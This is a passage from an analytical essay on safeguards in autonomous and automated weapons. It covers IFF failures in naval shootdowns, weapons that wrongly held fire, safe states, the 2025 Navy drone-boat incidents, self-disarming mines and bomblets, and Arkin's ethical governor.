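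By that night, the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing old information and sometimes failing to show encrypted replies. Link 16, the data network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Houthi forces in Yemen had begun firing drones and missiles at the group sooner than the crew expected.

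The watch changed as the jets were coming back, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw unknown contacts on their screens and came to treat them as anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times reports that investigators called the crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working "expectation and false belief".

IFF is particularly dangerous when it fails in this way, because crews treat the lack of a reply as information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile are in the air, and that working IFF gets a reply from 95 of the friendly aircraft. Six objects then give no reply, and each has about a 17% chance of being the missile. If the ship's equipment fails, all 101 give no reply, and the chance for each falls to about 1%. The screen shows the same blank beside the contact in both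 cases, so an operator who believes that the failed equipment works will overestimate the chance that a contact is hostile about seventeenfold.

A designer could detect such a failure by counting how many aircraft of known position are replying. A ship beside a carrier that is landing its jets should receive many replies, so a sharp drop would be good evidence that the equipment had failed rather than that fewer aircraft were nearby. Intermittent faults are harder to catch because the count may return to normal between checks.

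Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak "backup" from the crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, but omits the IFF fault. The War Zone's report on the full investigation gives the fault a large role and quotes a Navy officer who said that the IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting its ships' combat software. Investigators also found that several pieces of evidence on board pointed to friendly aircraft, and they held the captain responsible for the decision to fire. Both accounts can be true, since either better crew training or a clear warning on the screen might alone have prevented the shootdown.

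### Sea Wolf and the USS *Stark*

There is less evidence on weapons that wrongly held fire. The best-known example is Sea Wolf, a British naval missile system used in the 1982 Falklands War. Its designers built it to defend its own ship against fast missiles and aircraft, and in trials it had hit targets as small as a shell. In the Falklands, Argentine jets attacked in groups, very low and close together, and sometimes aimed at the ship next to the one carrying Sea Wolf.

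On 12 May the frigate *Brilliant* used Sea Wolf successfully against one group of jets. When a second group arrived, the system did not fire, and a bomb passed through the destroyer *Glasgow* without exploding. On 25 May the frigate *Broadsword* lost its targets while protecting the destroyer *Coventry*, and Argentine bombs then sank *Coventry*.

Published accounts differ on why the system did not fire. A common explanation is that the software could not choose between aircraft flying side by side, so it dropped them. Other accounts describe the computer resetting or switching itself off, which would be an ordinary malfunction. For the final attack on the *Coventry*, the usual account is that *Broadsword* had found the targets again when the *Coventry* turned across its line of fire. Depending on the explanation, the limit to monitor is the spacing between targets, the health of the computer,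 or whether the missile has a clear path. Only the first explanation fits a recognizer outside its tested conditions. In the third, holding fire may well have been correct, since firing would have endangered the ship that *Broadsword* was there to protect. The crew learned that the system had dropped its targets just seconds before the bombs fell, when there was little time to do anything else.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire in its own defence. It carried a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Engineers had designed the gun for this kind of attack, but the crew had not put it in automatic mode. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and Iraqi jets had flown over the Gulf many times without attacking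 American ships.

The gun might not have saved the *Stark*, because it stood near the stern and the ship's structure blocked part of its view ahead. The case is also not strictly one of false inhibition, since people rather than a monitor had disabled the automatic response. But designers of degraded modes can learn from it that a mode suited to peaceful conditions becomes dangerous when conditions change, and that a crew can easily lose track of which mode is active. A useful warning would have told the crew that an armed aircraft was approaching while the last line of defence was off, both of which the ship could determine.

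### Why wrongful shots dominate the record

Wrongful shots tend to be investigated closely because they leave wreckage and victims, and often anger a government. Britain and the US Army both investigated the Tornado's loss. Canada assembled a team from several departments to study PS752, and the US Navy's investigation of the *Gettysburg* runs to 152 pages. A failure to engage usually gets this much attention only when the target goes on to kill people, as at Dhahran and on the *Stark*.

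It is also hard to establish that a weapon was wrong to hold fire, because somebody has to identify the target, which has usually gone by then. Good recordings would help, but militaries have not always made them. The Patriots used in 1991 had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the U.S. Army learned about the drifting clock.

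The resulting record can be misleading, as the notional munition shows. A historian who counted official inquiries might find 20 for the version without a monitor, one for each wrong object it attacked, and none for the version that always holds fire outside its limits. The historian would conclude that the monitor had no drawbacks, because the 80 sound engagements it prevented would go unrecorded. Those 80 attacks would also go unrecorded when the version without a monitor made them, so the historian couldn't calculate how often silent operation ends badly.

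The 2003 Patriot record is better than most because the Defense Science Board published the number of friendly sorties. But the full report is classified, and its summary omits how often the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. The Navy redacted much of the *Gettysburg* report, and Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. These cases are good evidence that silent operation can kill and of how it does so, but they don't provide the error rates a designer would need to weigh that risk against the risk of false inhibition.

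### Can an autonomous weapon repeat the error?

Most of these shootdowns involved a single aircraft. Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous weapon making the same kind of mistake could do much more damage. Scharre supposes that such weapons work properly under most conditions, perhaps better than people do, but can fail badly in situations their programming doesn't cover.

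The argument depends on how long a failure lasts before a person corrects it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator can notice the first mistake and prevent the second. With a supervised weapon, the failure continues until the supervisor understands the problem and gets a command through. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene in time. Scharre writes that, in the extreme case, it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type could be doing the same.

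A rough formula makes the dependence clear. If N weapons each attack r times an hour, with an error rate e, and T hours pass before somebody stops them, the expected number of wrong attacks is

N × r × e × T,

up to the point where the ammunition runs out. Outside validated conditions nobody knows e, and the pace of battle largely determines r. A designer has most influence over T, and a monitor that notices haze within a minute shortens T without anyone having to know how badly the recognizer performs in haze.

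A loitering munition with one warhead can attack only once, but others in the fleet can repeat its mistake. If a unit launches 50 of the notional munitions into the same haze and each finds something to attack, at an error rate of 20% they would attack ten wrong objects on average. The actual number could vary widely around that average because the munitions all use the same recognizer. If haze makes a certain model of tractor look like an armoured vehicle to one of them, it will probably do the same to the rest.

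The cases above support Scharre only in part. People approved the shots at the Tornado and at PS752, but they did not prevent the errors because they had the same false information as their equipment. A pause between shots also did not guarantee that anyone would learn from the first one. The Patriot force had well over a week to react to the Tornado's loss before it shot down the F/A-18. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, someone radioed the ship to ask it to stop shooting, but according to Air Force Times, the officer running the carrier group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Scharre acknowledges that people make mistakes and that semi-autonomous weapons can fail.

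The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Press accounts don't explain why, so this is weak evidence, but when a weapon needs a separate decision for each shot, somebody can at least stop before the next one. Once a munition has left its operator's radio range, the operator can no longer stop it, and unless its designers have given it a monitor, it will continue until it attacks something or runs out of power.

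## Why do weapons often lack a safe state?

After an engagement inhibition prevents an attack, the weapon often still has a live warhead and a limited supply of power. It then needs a safe state, in which it can remain without causing or suffering unacceptable harm. Many weapons have no such state, or have one only for part of a mission.

### Trains, airliners and steering motors

Some machines are safe when they stop. Flight Safety Australia's *Parallel tracks* credits the railways with inventing fail-safe design, in which a machine that breaks down ends up in a harmless or nearly harmless state. It gives the Westinghouse brake of 1872 as an example. In this brake, air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or a coupling separates, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. A stopped train can normally stay where it is, although there are exceptions,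 such as a fire on board in a tunnel.

An airliner cannot stop in mid-flight, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure. Designers usually achieve this by installing spare computers and actuators.

Engineers often call machines of the railway kind fail-passive, but the term has a narrower meaning in aviation. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European aviation regulator's rules for landing in poor visibility, requires a fail-passive automatic landing system to detect and neutralize almost any failure before it noticeably disturbs the aircraft's path, attitude or trim. The pilot then lands by hand or climbs away. Under the same rules, a fail-operational system can complete the landing after a first failure, but from then on it is only fail-passive. The autopilot can safely stop because a pilot is there to take over,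 so EASA also requires that the pilot be able to climb away from any point down to touchdown without exceptional skill. A munition that reverts to operator designation is fail-passive in much the same sense, if an operator is available.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". In its terms, a system is fail-safe if it stops working and stays in a safe state, fail-degraded if it carries on safely with reduced performance, and fail-unsafe if it can't maintain a safe state at all. These labels apply to a particular combination of faults, so the same machine can be fail-safe for one fault and fail-unsafe for another. Under this taxonomy, a minimal risk condition isn't necessarily a safe state.

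One of their examples is a car with two electric steering motors. If one develops a fault, the faulty motor stops applying force. This is safe if the other motor is strong enough to steer alone, but otherwise the driver may be unable to steer. Whether a part can safely stop therefore depends on the rest of the system. A ship's gun that has switched itself off is in a safe state because it poses almost no risk, but the ship is not safe if a missile is approaching.

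### What happens if the weapon does nothing?

"Just hold fire" has different consequences for different weapons. The times below are rough, and individual models vary widely.

| Weapon | Who bears the risk | How long it can do nothing | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | The ship's crew | Indefinitely in peacetime, seconds under attack | A missile hits the ship, or another defence stops it |
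| Ground air-defence battery | The people and sites it protects, and its own crew | Indefinitely in peacetime, seconds to minutes under attack | The incoming weapon lands, or a neighbouring battery takes over |
| Missile in flight | People below, and anyone it was meant to protect | Seconds to minutes | Impact or self-destruction |
| Loitering munition | People below, and the unit that needed the strike | Minutes to hours | An empty tank or flat battery |
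| Armed uncrewed boat | Other vessels, and crews sent to recover it | Hours to days | A tow, a collision, grounding or capture |
| Mine | Anyone who passes, and troops relying on the minefield | Up to decades | Clearance, self-neutralization or an explosion |

A missile that flies just above the waves at 300 metres a second might come over a ship's radar horizon about 25 km away, 83 seconds before impact. A gun that can reach it only in the last 2 km has less than seven seconds to stop it. If a monitor blocks the gun during those seconds, the crew has no time to get a second opinion. The *Stark* was in roughly this position in 1987, with its gun out of automatic mode.

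If two ground batteries cover the same airfield, one can hold fire while the other keeps operating, and the airfield still has some protection. Neither can cover for the other if haze or a shared software fault affects both.

Once a missile or munition is in flight, it has to come down somewhere. A typical missile's rocket motor burns out early and the missile then coasts, so it can't circle while someone investigates. The remaining choices are where it lands and whether the warhead explodes. Even a crash without a warhead can do damage. In August 2025, one of Anduril's interceptor drones crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

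A warhead that lands without exploding can kill whoever finds it, and the risk from forgotten mines adds up over time. If each mine in a field of 10,000 had a one in a thousand chance per year of injuring someone, the field would injure about ten people in the first year and about 490 over 50 years. If a mine with a learned recognizer held fire outside its validated conditions, the explosive would still be in place, and the recognizer might let it fire once conditions improved. To become safe, the mine would have to disarm itself permanently, but then the troops relying on the minefield would lose their barrier.

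### The drone boats of 2025

An armed boat seems more likely than a missile to have a safe state because it can idle its engine and float, but the US Navy had trouble with stationary boats in two tests off California in 2025.

*'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (Holliday et al., 2025), a Wall Street Journal article on Anduril, describes a May 2025 exercise in which the Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 uncrewed boats from a combat ship. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. The motionless boats were a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore.

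The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. In the Navy's follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and said the company had misguided the military. According to Holliday and colleagues, the sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy maintained that the exercise had been safe.

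Anduril disputed the significance of the incident. According to Chomsky's summary in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company attributed the towing of "several" vessels to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to surface because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside.

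The company's point about where to find faults is reasonable, and idling was probably better than continuing with inputs that the software couldn't accept. But the published accounts don't explain what the boats rejected, so we can't tell whether the safeguard tripped unnecessarily. They also don't mention target recognition, so the incident shows the consequences of stopping but not how well a monitor detects that a recognizer has left its validated conditions.

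In July another boat stalled during a Navy test. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters article carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reports that while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed. Nothing suggests that a safeguard had stopped the first boat, but any boat that stops in traffic depends on the others to avoid it.

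*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (Manson, 2026), an extract from the book *Project Maven*, describes an accident on 23 June. A towboat was pulling an uncrewed boat out to sea with its autonomy mode turned off when the mode came on unexpectedly. The mode required the uncrewed boat to keep 80 metres from all other objects, which was impossible while it was tied to the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way of taking control of the uncrewed boat, which sped away, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing him into the water. Another captain steered between him and the uncrewed boat, and a third towboat picked him up without serious injury.

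Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomy mode. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an accidental command had turned on the engine. Keeping a distance from everything is sensible in open water but became dangerous under tow, when the designers had meant the lock to keep autonomy mode off. Afterwards the boats received a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their current mode.

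According to Manson, the people running the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Since then, *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (Amir, 2026) has reported that a crewless sailboat fired two live missiles during RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise. If a boat like that broke down at sea, a recovery crew would have to approach loaded launchers, and an enemy might reach them first. In September 2022, an Iranian warship seized two unarmed American drone boats in the Red Sea and held them overnight.

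### Enemies and broken links

Road users rarely try to exploit a car's fallback, though protesters in San Francisco deliberately immobilized robotaxis in 2023. An enemy has a much stronger motive to exploit a weapon's. If fog covers a harbour for 5% of the year and makes its defences hold fire, an attack at a random time has a 5% chance of coming in fog. But an enemy who knows about the weakness can wait for fog every time, so the designer can't estimate the risk of holding fire from weather records alone.

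Jamming can also cut a weapon's link to its operators. In the reply that Chomsky summarizes, Anduril said that early in the war in Ukraine intense electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Without a link, an operator can't designate a target for a munition, and the munition can't transmit where it came down, so its designers have to choose a response that works without either.

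### How the least harmful option changes in flight

Suppose the notional loitering munition from the first section can fly for 60 minutes and, unlike many such munitions, can land again. Its search area is 15 minutes from the launch site. To return with five minutes in reserve, it must leave the area 40 minutes after launch, so it can search for 25 minutes. If it didn't have to return, it could search for 45 minutes. Keeping the option to return therefore reduces its search time by 20 minutes, or 44%.

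| Stage | Likely least harmful response to an exceeded limit |
|---|---|
| In the launcher | Stay there |
| Up to 40 minutes after launch | Wait for conditions to improve, then fly back if they don't |
| From 40 to 60 minutes | Disarm and come down on the emptiest ground within reach |
| Start of the dive | Pull up, then return or come down elsewhere |
| Last few seconds of the dive | Steer aside or disarm |
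| On the ground | Stay disarmed until a specialist removes it |

If haze arrives 20 minutes after launch, the munition has enough fuel to circle for a while and still return. If it arrives at 39 minutes, circling would use up the fuel needed for the return flight. A fixed rule such as "loiter for ten minutes, then return" would work in the first case but fail in the second, so the rule must depend on how much fuel remains.

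During the dive the options disappear within seconds. A munition that can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared, with t seconds left, can move its point of impact by roughly

½ × a × t².

A munition that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, can shift its impact point by 90 metres with three seconds left, 40 metres with two and 10 metres with one. If the warhead is dangerous within 20 metres, the munition must start turning at least 1.4 seconds before impact to spare the object it was aimed at. A monitor that takes two seconds to confirm a problem would have to detect the first sign at least 3.4 seconds before impact.

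After that, the munition has passed its point of no return, and nobody can stop or divert the attack unless the fuze can still prevent the explosion. Diverting the munition also helps only if there are fewer people in the new place. A munition that has just detected that its recognizer may be unreliable could, like the Cruise taxi, make matters worse by moving.

### When holding fire is safe

Weapons do have a safe state in some situations. Before launch, a munition in its tube with an unarmed fuze can usually wait for months, and a fixed target such as a bridge will probably still be there the next day. Even a close-in gun can safely be off in a harbour where nobody expects an attack. A safe state is hardest to find for defensive weapons under attack and for munitions already in the air.

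The danger also depends on where a munition comes down. A warhead that is dangerous within 20 metres has a danger area of about 0.00126 square kilometres. Multiplying that area by the population density gives the expected number of people inside it. This is 0.006 on farmland with five people per square kilometre, or about one person in every 160 crashes, and about six in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. These figures ignore shelter and assume that the warhead explodes at a random spot. Disarming it would reduce the immediate danger, though someone would still have to find and remove it.

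The farmland figure also shows that lacking a perfectly safe state is a poor reason to attack. Outside its limits, the notional munition picks a wrong object in one attack out of five. Some of those objects would be unoccupied, but a tractor in a field often has a driver. Coming down on open farmland would probably endanger far fewer bystanders than continuing the attack, and coming down in open sea might endanger fewer still. This comparison leaves out the harm done by a real target that escapes, which could be large.

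Recoverable munitions can return after launch instead of attacking. Anduril's Roadrunner, unveiled in 2023, is a jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and can land again if it isn't used against a target. Infantry can recall the FireFly, a small rotor-driven munition from the Israeli company Rafael. A commander can therefore launch such a weapon early on weak evidence, and if it wrongly holds fire, it may still be recovered.

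Recovery cuts into search time, and it requires navigation that works under jamming and a landing place that the same haze hasn't obscured. The fuze must disarm reliably enough for a soldier to approach the munition, and the enemy may follow the munition back to the unit that launched it. An interceptor that turns back from a real missile can land safely, but the people it was defending are no better off than if it had never launched.

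## Which weapons already divert, hold fire or disarm themselves?

Several weapons in service can break off an attack or make themselves harmless. Most public information about them comes from short descriptions by manufacturers and air forces, which cover what triggers each response but rarely how well it works.

| Weapon | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Storm Shadow cruise missile | The camera image does not match a stored picture | Flies to a crash point |
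| Brimstone anti-armour missile | It reaches a set distance without finding a target | Self-destructs |
| Switchblade loitering munition | An operator cancels the attack | Pulls away and can attack again |
| Moored sea mine under the 1907 rules | It breaks loose from its anchor | Becomes harmless |
| M85 artillery bomblet | It has armed but not exploded on impact | Self-destructs after a delay |

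None of these triggers directly tests whether a recognizer is still within its validated conditions.

### Storm Shadow's stored picture

British and French aircraft fire the Storm Shadow missile at fixed targets such as bunkers. It navigates by satellite, inertial sensors and the shape of the terrain. Near the target, an infrared camera compares the scene with a picture that planners loaded before the mission, according to the manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2019). The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands* adds that the software picks the exact point to hit without an operator. After launch, nobody can control the missile, change its target or make it self-destruct, according to Forces News' *Storm Shadow Missiles Used Against Daesh*.

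Any decision to call off the attack therefore has to be automatic. According to UK Defence Journal, if the missile can't locate its target, it diverts to a crash point to prevent collateral damage. MBDA's datasheet doesn't mention this feature. A 2003 Royal Air Force booklet, *Aircraft and Weapons*, limits the diversion to cases with a high risk of collateral damage. In other cases the missile presumably attacks the position given by its navigation system. If so, planners choose before launch what the missile will do if it can't find the target, when they know what is near the target but not how the weather will affect the missile's image of it.

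A failed match is a useful warning because it can have many causes, and the missile can divert without identifying which one. Haze can blur the image, snow can cover a roof, and an earlier strike can change a building's outline. An enemy might also cause a false inhibition on purpose. The War Zone suggests that Russia may have repainted some of its warships partly to disrupt this kind of matching.

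But a successful match doesn't show that conditions are normal. Suppose the software scores similarity from 0 to 1 and the missile attacks at 0.8 or above (these numbers are invented). On a clear day the right bunker scores 0.95, and a similar bunker next door scores 0.7 because its door is on the other side. If haze hides both doors, both bunkers might score 0.85. The missile would then accept either one instead of diverting.

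Storm Shadow looks for one known building, so planners can give it a picture to match. The notional munition from the first section has a harder task because it looks for any armoured vehicle. Nobody can photograph in advance the particular tank it will meet, so it can't use a failed match as a warning.

The diversion also depends on the missile's navigation. A missile that has drifted 2 km off course will scan the wrong ground, fail to find a match, and then head for its crash point with the same 2 km error. That might not matter if the crash point is in the middle of a large lake, but it would if the planners had chosen a small quarry beside a village. The Cruise taxi's pullover had the same weakness, because the false information behind the original problem also guided the response.

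A missile that comes down without hitting its target can also help the enemy. In 2023 Russian forces recovered a Storm Shadow with its rear fuselage nearly intact and its warhead lying nearby. According to The War Zone, it had either malfunctioned or been hit by enemy fire. Nothing indicates that it had diverted, but a diverted missile could leave similar wreckage.

### Brimstone's three distances

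Brimstone is a British missile that uses radar to find armoured vehicles. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a presentation by a squadron's weapons leader, lists what the crew enters before launch, including the target's position and the distances at which the missile should start searching, stop searching and self-destruct.

Starting late lets the missile fly safely over friendly troops, according to Army Technology. The crew can also set it to accept targets only inside a specified area, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a "kill box". These limits reduce the harm a bad recognizer can do, even if nobody knows how bad it is. Suppose an area has one tractor for every two square kilometres. A 4 km by 1 km search box will contain two tractors on average, and a box a quarter of that size will contain an average of half a tractor. The smaller box therefore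 exposes a quarter as many tractors to being mistaken for tanks, whatever the chance of each mistake.

Brimstone's self-destruct distance protects against a different problem, a missile that finds no target and keeps flying. If heavy rain made the radar miss every tank, the missile would destroy itself at that distance. But if the rain made a tractor look like a tank, the missile would hit the tractor before flying that far. False targets like this are usually worse for bystanders than missed ones.

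Army Technology notes that Brimstone's short-wavelength radar works through smoke and dust but weakens faster than conventional radar in rain, sleet and fog. It still describes the missile as able to operate in all weather. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the missile measures rain and changes its behaviour in response.

Brimstone hit with 21 of 22 missiles in the Royal Air Force's evaluation trials, according to Mulholland. That is a good result, but with so few firings the true miss rate in those conditions could still have been as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. The trials are also weak evidence about self-destruction, because a missile that hits its target never reaches its self-destruct distance. At most one of the 22 firings could have tested the mechanism, though the manufacturer may well have tested it separately.

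A later version, Brimstone 2, missed once in 11 trial firings. CSIS reports that the missile was launched too close to its target to acquire it in time. An aircraft could check this limit before firing, because it usually has the distance to the target. It would be much harder to check from the aircraft whether the radar will confuse two vehicles 20 km away.

The Royal Air Force later asked for a version that lets a person guide the missile with a laser, to reduce the risk of collateral damage. CSIS dates this urgent request to 2007 and Army Technology dates it to May 2008. The new version entered service in December 2008. According to MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), the missile can now home on the laser alone, combine laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, or find targets by itself after launch. The two laser modes resemble the notional munition's option of reverting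 to operator designation, except that the crew chooses the mode. People took months to recognize the need for a new mode and add it, whereas the notional munition may have to change mode within seconds.

Brimstone remains in service on the Typhoon fighter. According to Think Defence, the Ministry of Defence said in October 2026 that it had cleared the newest version for use on the Protector drone.

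### Waving off an attack

The American company AeroVironment, now called AV, makes a family of loitering munitions called Switchblade. Its announcement of a larger model, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), describes a "wave-off" feature that lets operators abort an attack if they see non-combatants near the target, and later send the munition back to the same target or a different one. An operator of the smaller Switchblade 300 can cancel an attack until a few seconds before impact, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The Switchblade 300 can't be recovered, but it can be destroyed in flight if the battery is running out and no target has appeared.

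A mistaken wave-off matters much less than a mistaken diversion because the weapon can attack again. If Storm Shadow diverts from the right bunker, the attacker loses the missile. If a Switchblade operator waves off after mistaking a scarecrow for a farmer, the munition can circle and try again. The latest Switchblade 300 can loiter for about 20 minutes, so if each new approach takes two minutes, an operator could make several such mistakes before the battery runs out, though the target may leave in the meantime.

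Wave-off is also the only response in the table that can be based on almost anything visible. An operator who sees the picture turning grey can call off the attack because of the haze, even though nobody designed wave-off for that purpose. But this depends on the operator distrusting the munition's software. Newer Switchblades have onboard computer vision that detects and classifies people, vehicles and vessels by day or night, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025). If that software labels a blurred tractor as a military vehicle, the operator may trust the label more than the picture, much as the Patriot crew trusted the symbol for an anti-radiation missile in 2003.

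Wave-off also needs a working radio link. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link. This helps the attacker if jamming cuts the link, but it also means the operator can't call off the attack if it turns out to be a mistake. AV says hundreds of combat engagements have shaped the Switchblade's design, but there seems to be no public count of how often operators have waved off an attack or how often they were right to.

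### Mines and torpedoes that become harmless

The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) requires some weapons to disarm themselves. A floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

The rule for anchored mines comes closest to an engagement inhibition for a weapon that has left its validated conditions. A mine that breaks its cable may still work perfectly, but it is no longer where its users intended, and it will explode against any ship it meets. It doesn't need to distinguish a warship from a ferry to disarm itself. A switch held closed by the cable's tension is enough, because it opens when the cable goes slack. The notional munition needs a more complicated test to detect haze over farmland.

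The convention had serious gaps. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules bound the parties only if every country fighting in the war had joined, and according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have never strictly applied since. They also cover only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones triggered by a ship's magnetism or sound. According to the same article, the convention still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

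The technical annex to the amended mines protocol of 1996 sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it by using up an essential component, such as a battery. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

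Out of 10,000 such mines, the annex allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct, but no more than ten to still work as mines after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail, the backup has to work in at least 99% of them. A battery makes a good backup because it runs down without anything having to move or ignite.

These figures are design requirements. The failure rate in use depends on how the mines were stored, how they landed and how the weather affected them afterwards.

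### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter by the dozen, shows how much results in tests and in use can differ. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel made at least two versions and that only the newer one has a self-destruct device, which is meant to destroy any bomblet that fails to explode on impact. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, producers presented test results with failure rates as low as 1%, which persuaded Norway and other countries to buy munitions of this kind.

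Israel used the M85 in southern Lebanon in 2006. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places where the self-destructing version had landed and estimated that about 10% had failed to explode. The three sites with the best data had failure rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. These figures may be too low because they exclude cases in which a whole container failed to open properly. For a shell carrying 49 bomblets, a 1% failure rate means about one dud in every two shells, and a 10% rate means about five in every shell.

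Many of the duds were damaged before they could arm. The shell's spin helps arm the bomblets, but a larger firing charge makes the shell spin faster, and faster spin produced more duds. Some bomblets were crushed as they left the shell, some were hit by fragments from other bomblets, and some lost the ribbon that trails behind them. In many of these cases, a slide inside the bomblet never moved into its armed position, so neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct device could work.

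This limits what a better self-destruct device could achieve. In an invented example, the impact fuze fails in 5% of armed bomblets and the self-destruct device fails in a tenth of those, leaving 0.5% as duds. If damage also prevents 9.5% of all bomblets from arming, the overall dud rate rises to about 10%, and a perfect self-destruct device would reduce it only to 9.5%. Multiplying the two mechanisms' failure rates gives the correct dud rate only if they fail independently, and here the same damage disables both.

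The tests had missed much of this partly because they took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct device is rarely needed. If the fuze works in 99% of 1,000 test bomblets, only ten are left to test the device. King and colleagues concluded that such tests leave it largely untested. Age may also matter. Norwegian tests in 2006 found a failure rate slightly above 1%, but those bomblets were six or seven years younger than the ones Israel used in Lebanon.

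The M85 still failed much less often than American bomblets without self-destruct devices. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to the device and how much to better design, younger stock or more careful manufacture. They also concluded that an unarmed dud can still be dangerous, because in sensitivity tests, forces similar to those of rough handling or transport could arm such bomblets and then set them off.

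The dispute has revived because Lithuania has left the treaty that bans cluster munitions, and supporters of these weapons point to improved self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid argues in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) that no new design changes the main findings on the M85, and that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, given how many bomblets of all types fell there. The charity campaigns for the ban, but its estimate of duds is simple arithmetic that doesn't depend on its view of new designs.

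The M85 shows that a fallback has validated conditions too, and in the notional munition these must be wider than the recognizer's. If engineers test both the recognizer and the disarming mechanism only in clear daylight over temperate farmland, the munition will use the mechanism only in conditions where nobody has tested it. They would have to test the disarming mechanism at dusk, in haze and over desert, and trigger it deliberately, since a munition that performs well in trials will seldom need it.

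### Arkin's ethical governor

Researchers have also proposed weapons that check each attack against a set of rules. The best-known proposal is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in a 2007 report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

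The governor withholds permission to fire by default. To be permitted, an attack must break none of the governor's prohibitions, which come from the laws of war, and fulfil at least one obligation, such as an order to attack a certain kind of target in a certain area. The governor then searches for a weapon and firing position that would keep civilian harm acceptably low, and blocks the attack if it finds none. In one simulation by Arkin's group, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor refused permission because a cemetery was a protected place.

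Arkin argues that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they don't need to shoot first to save their own lives. This is a good argument for a patrol robot that meets a stranger at night, but a weaker one for a ship's gun, because the gun protects a crew.

The main objection is that the governor may receive wrong information. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has argued that robots lack the sensing and understanding needed to tell combatants from civilians. A rule against attacking civilians does not protect a farmer whom the robot classifies as a soldier. Arkin's design requires adequate certainty about the target, but an unreliable recognizer may also give unreliable estimates of its certainty.

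The governor would permit attacks on all 20 wrong objects that the notional munition picks outside its limits, because each is reported to it as an "armoured vehicle" and it has no rule against attacking one. But if three of the 20 stand in a village that the map marks as protected, the governor blocks those three attacks, and the other 17 go ahead. The village rule works because it depends on position, which the munition can measure without its recognizer.

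Some legal rules are also hard to turn into software. A programmer can store the outline of a cemetery as a no-fire area, but judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive means comparing it with the attack's military value, which can change within minutes. Arkin's proposal is much more convincing on fixed prohibitions than on that comparison.

### The minimally just weapon

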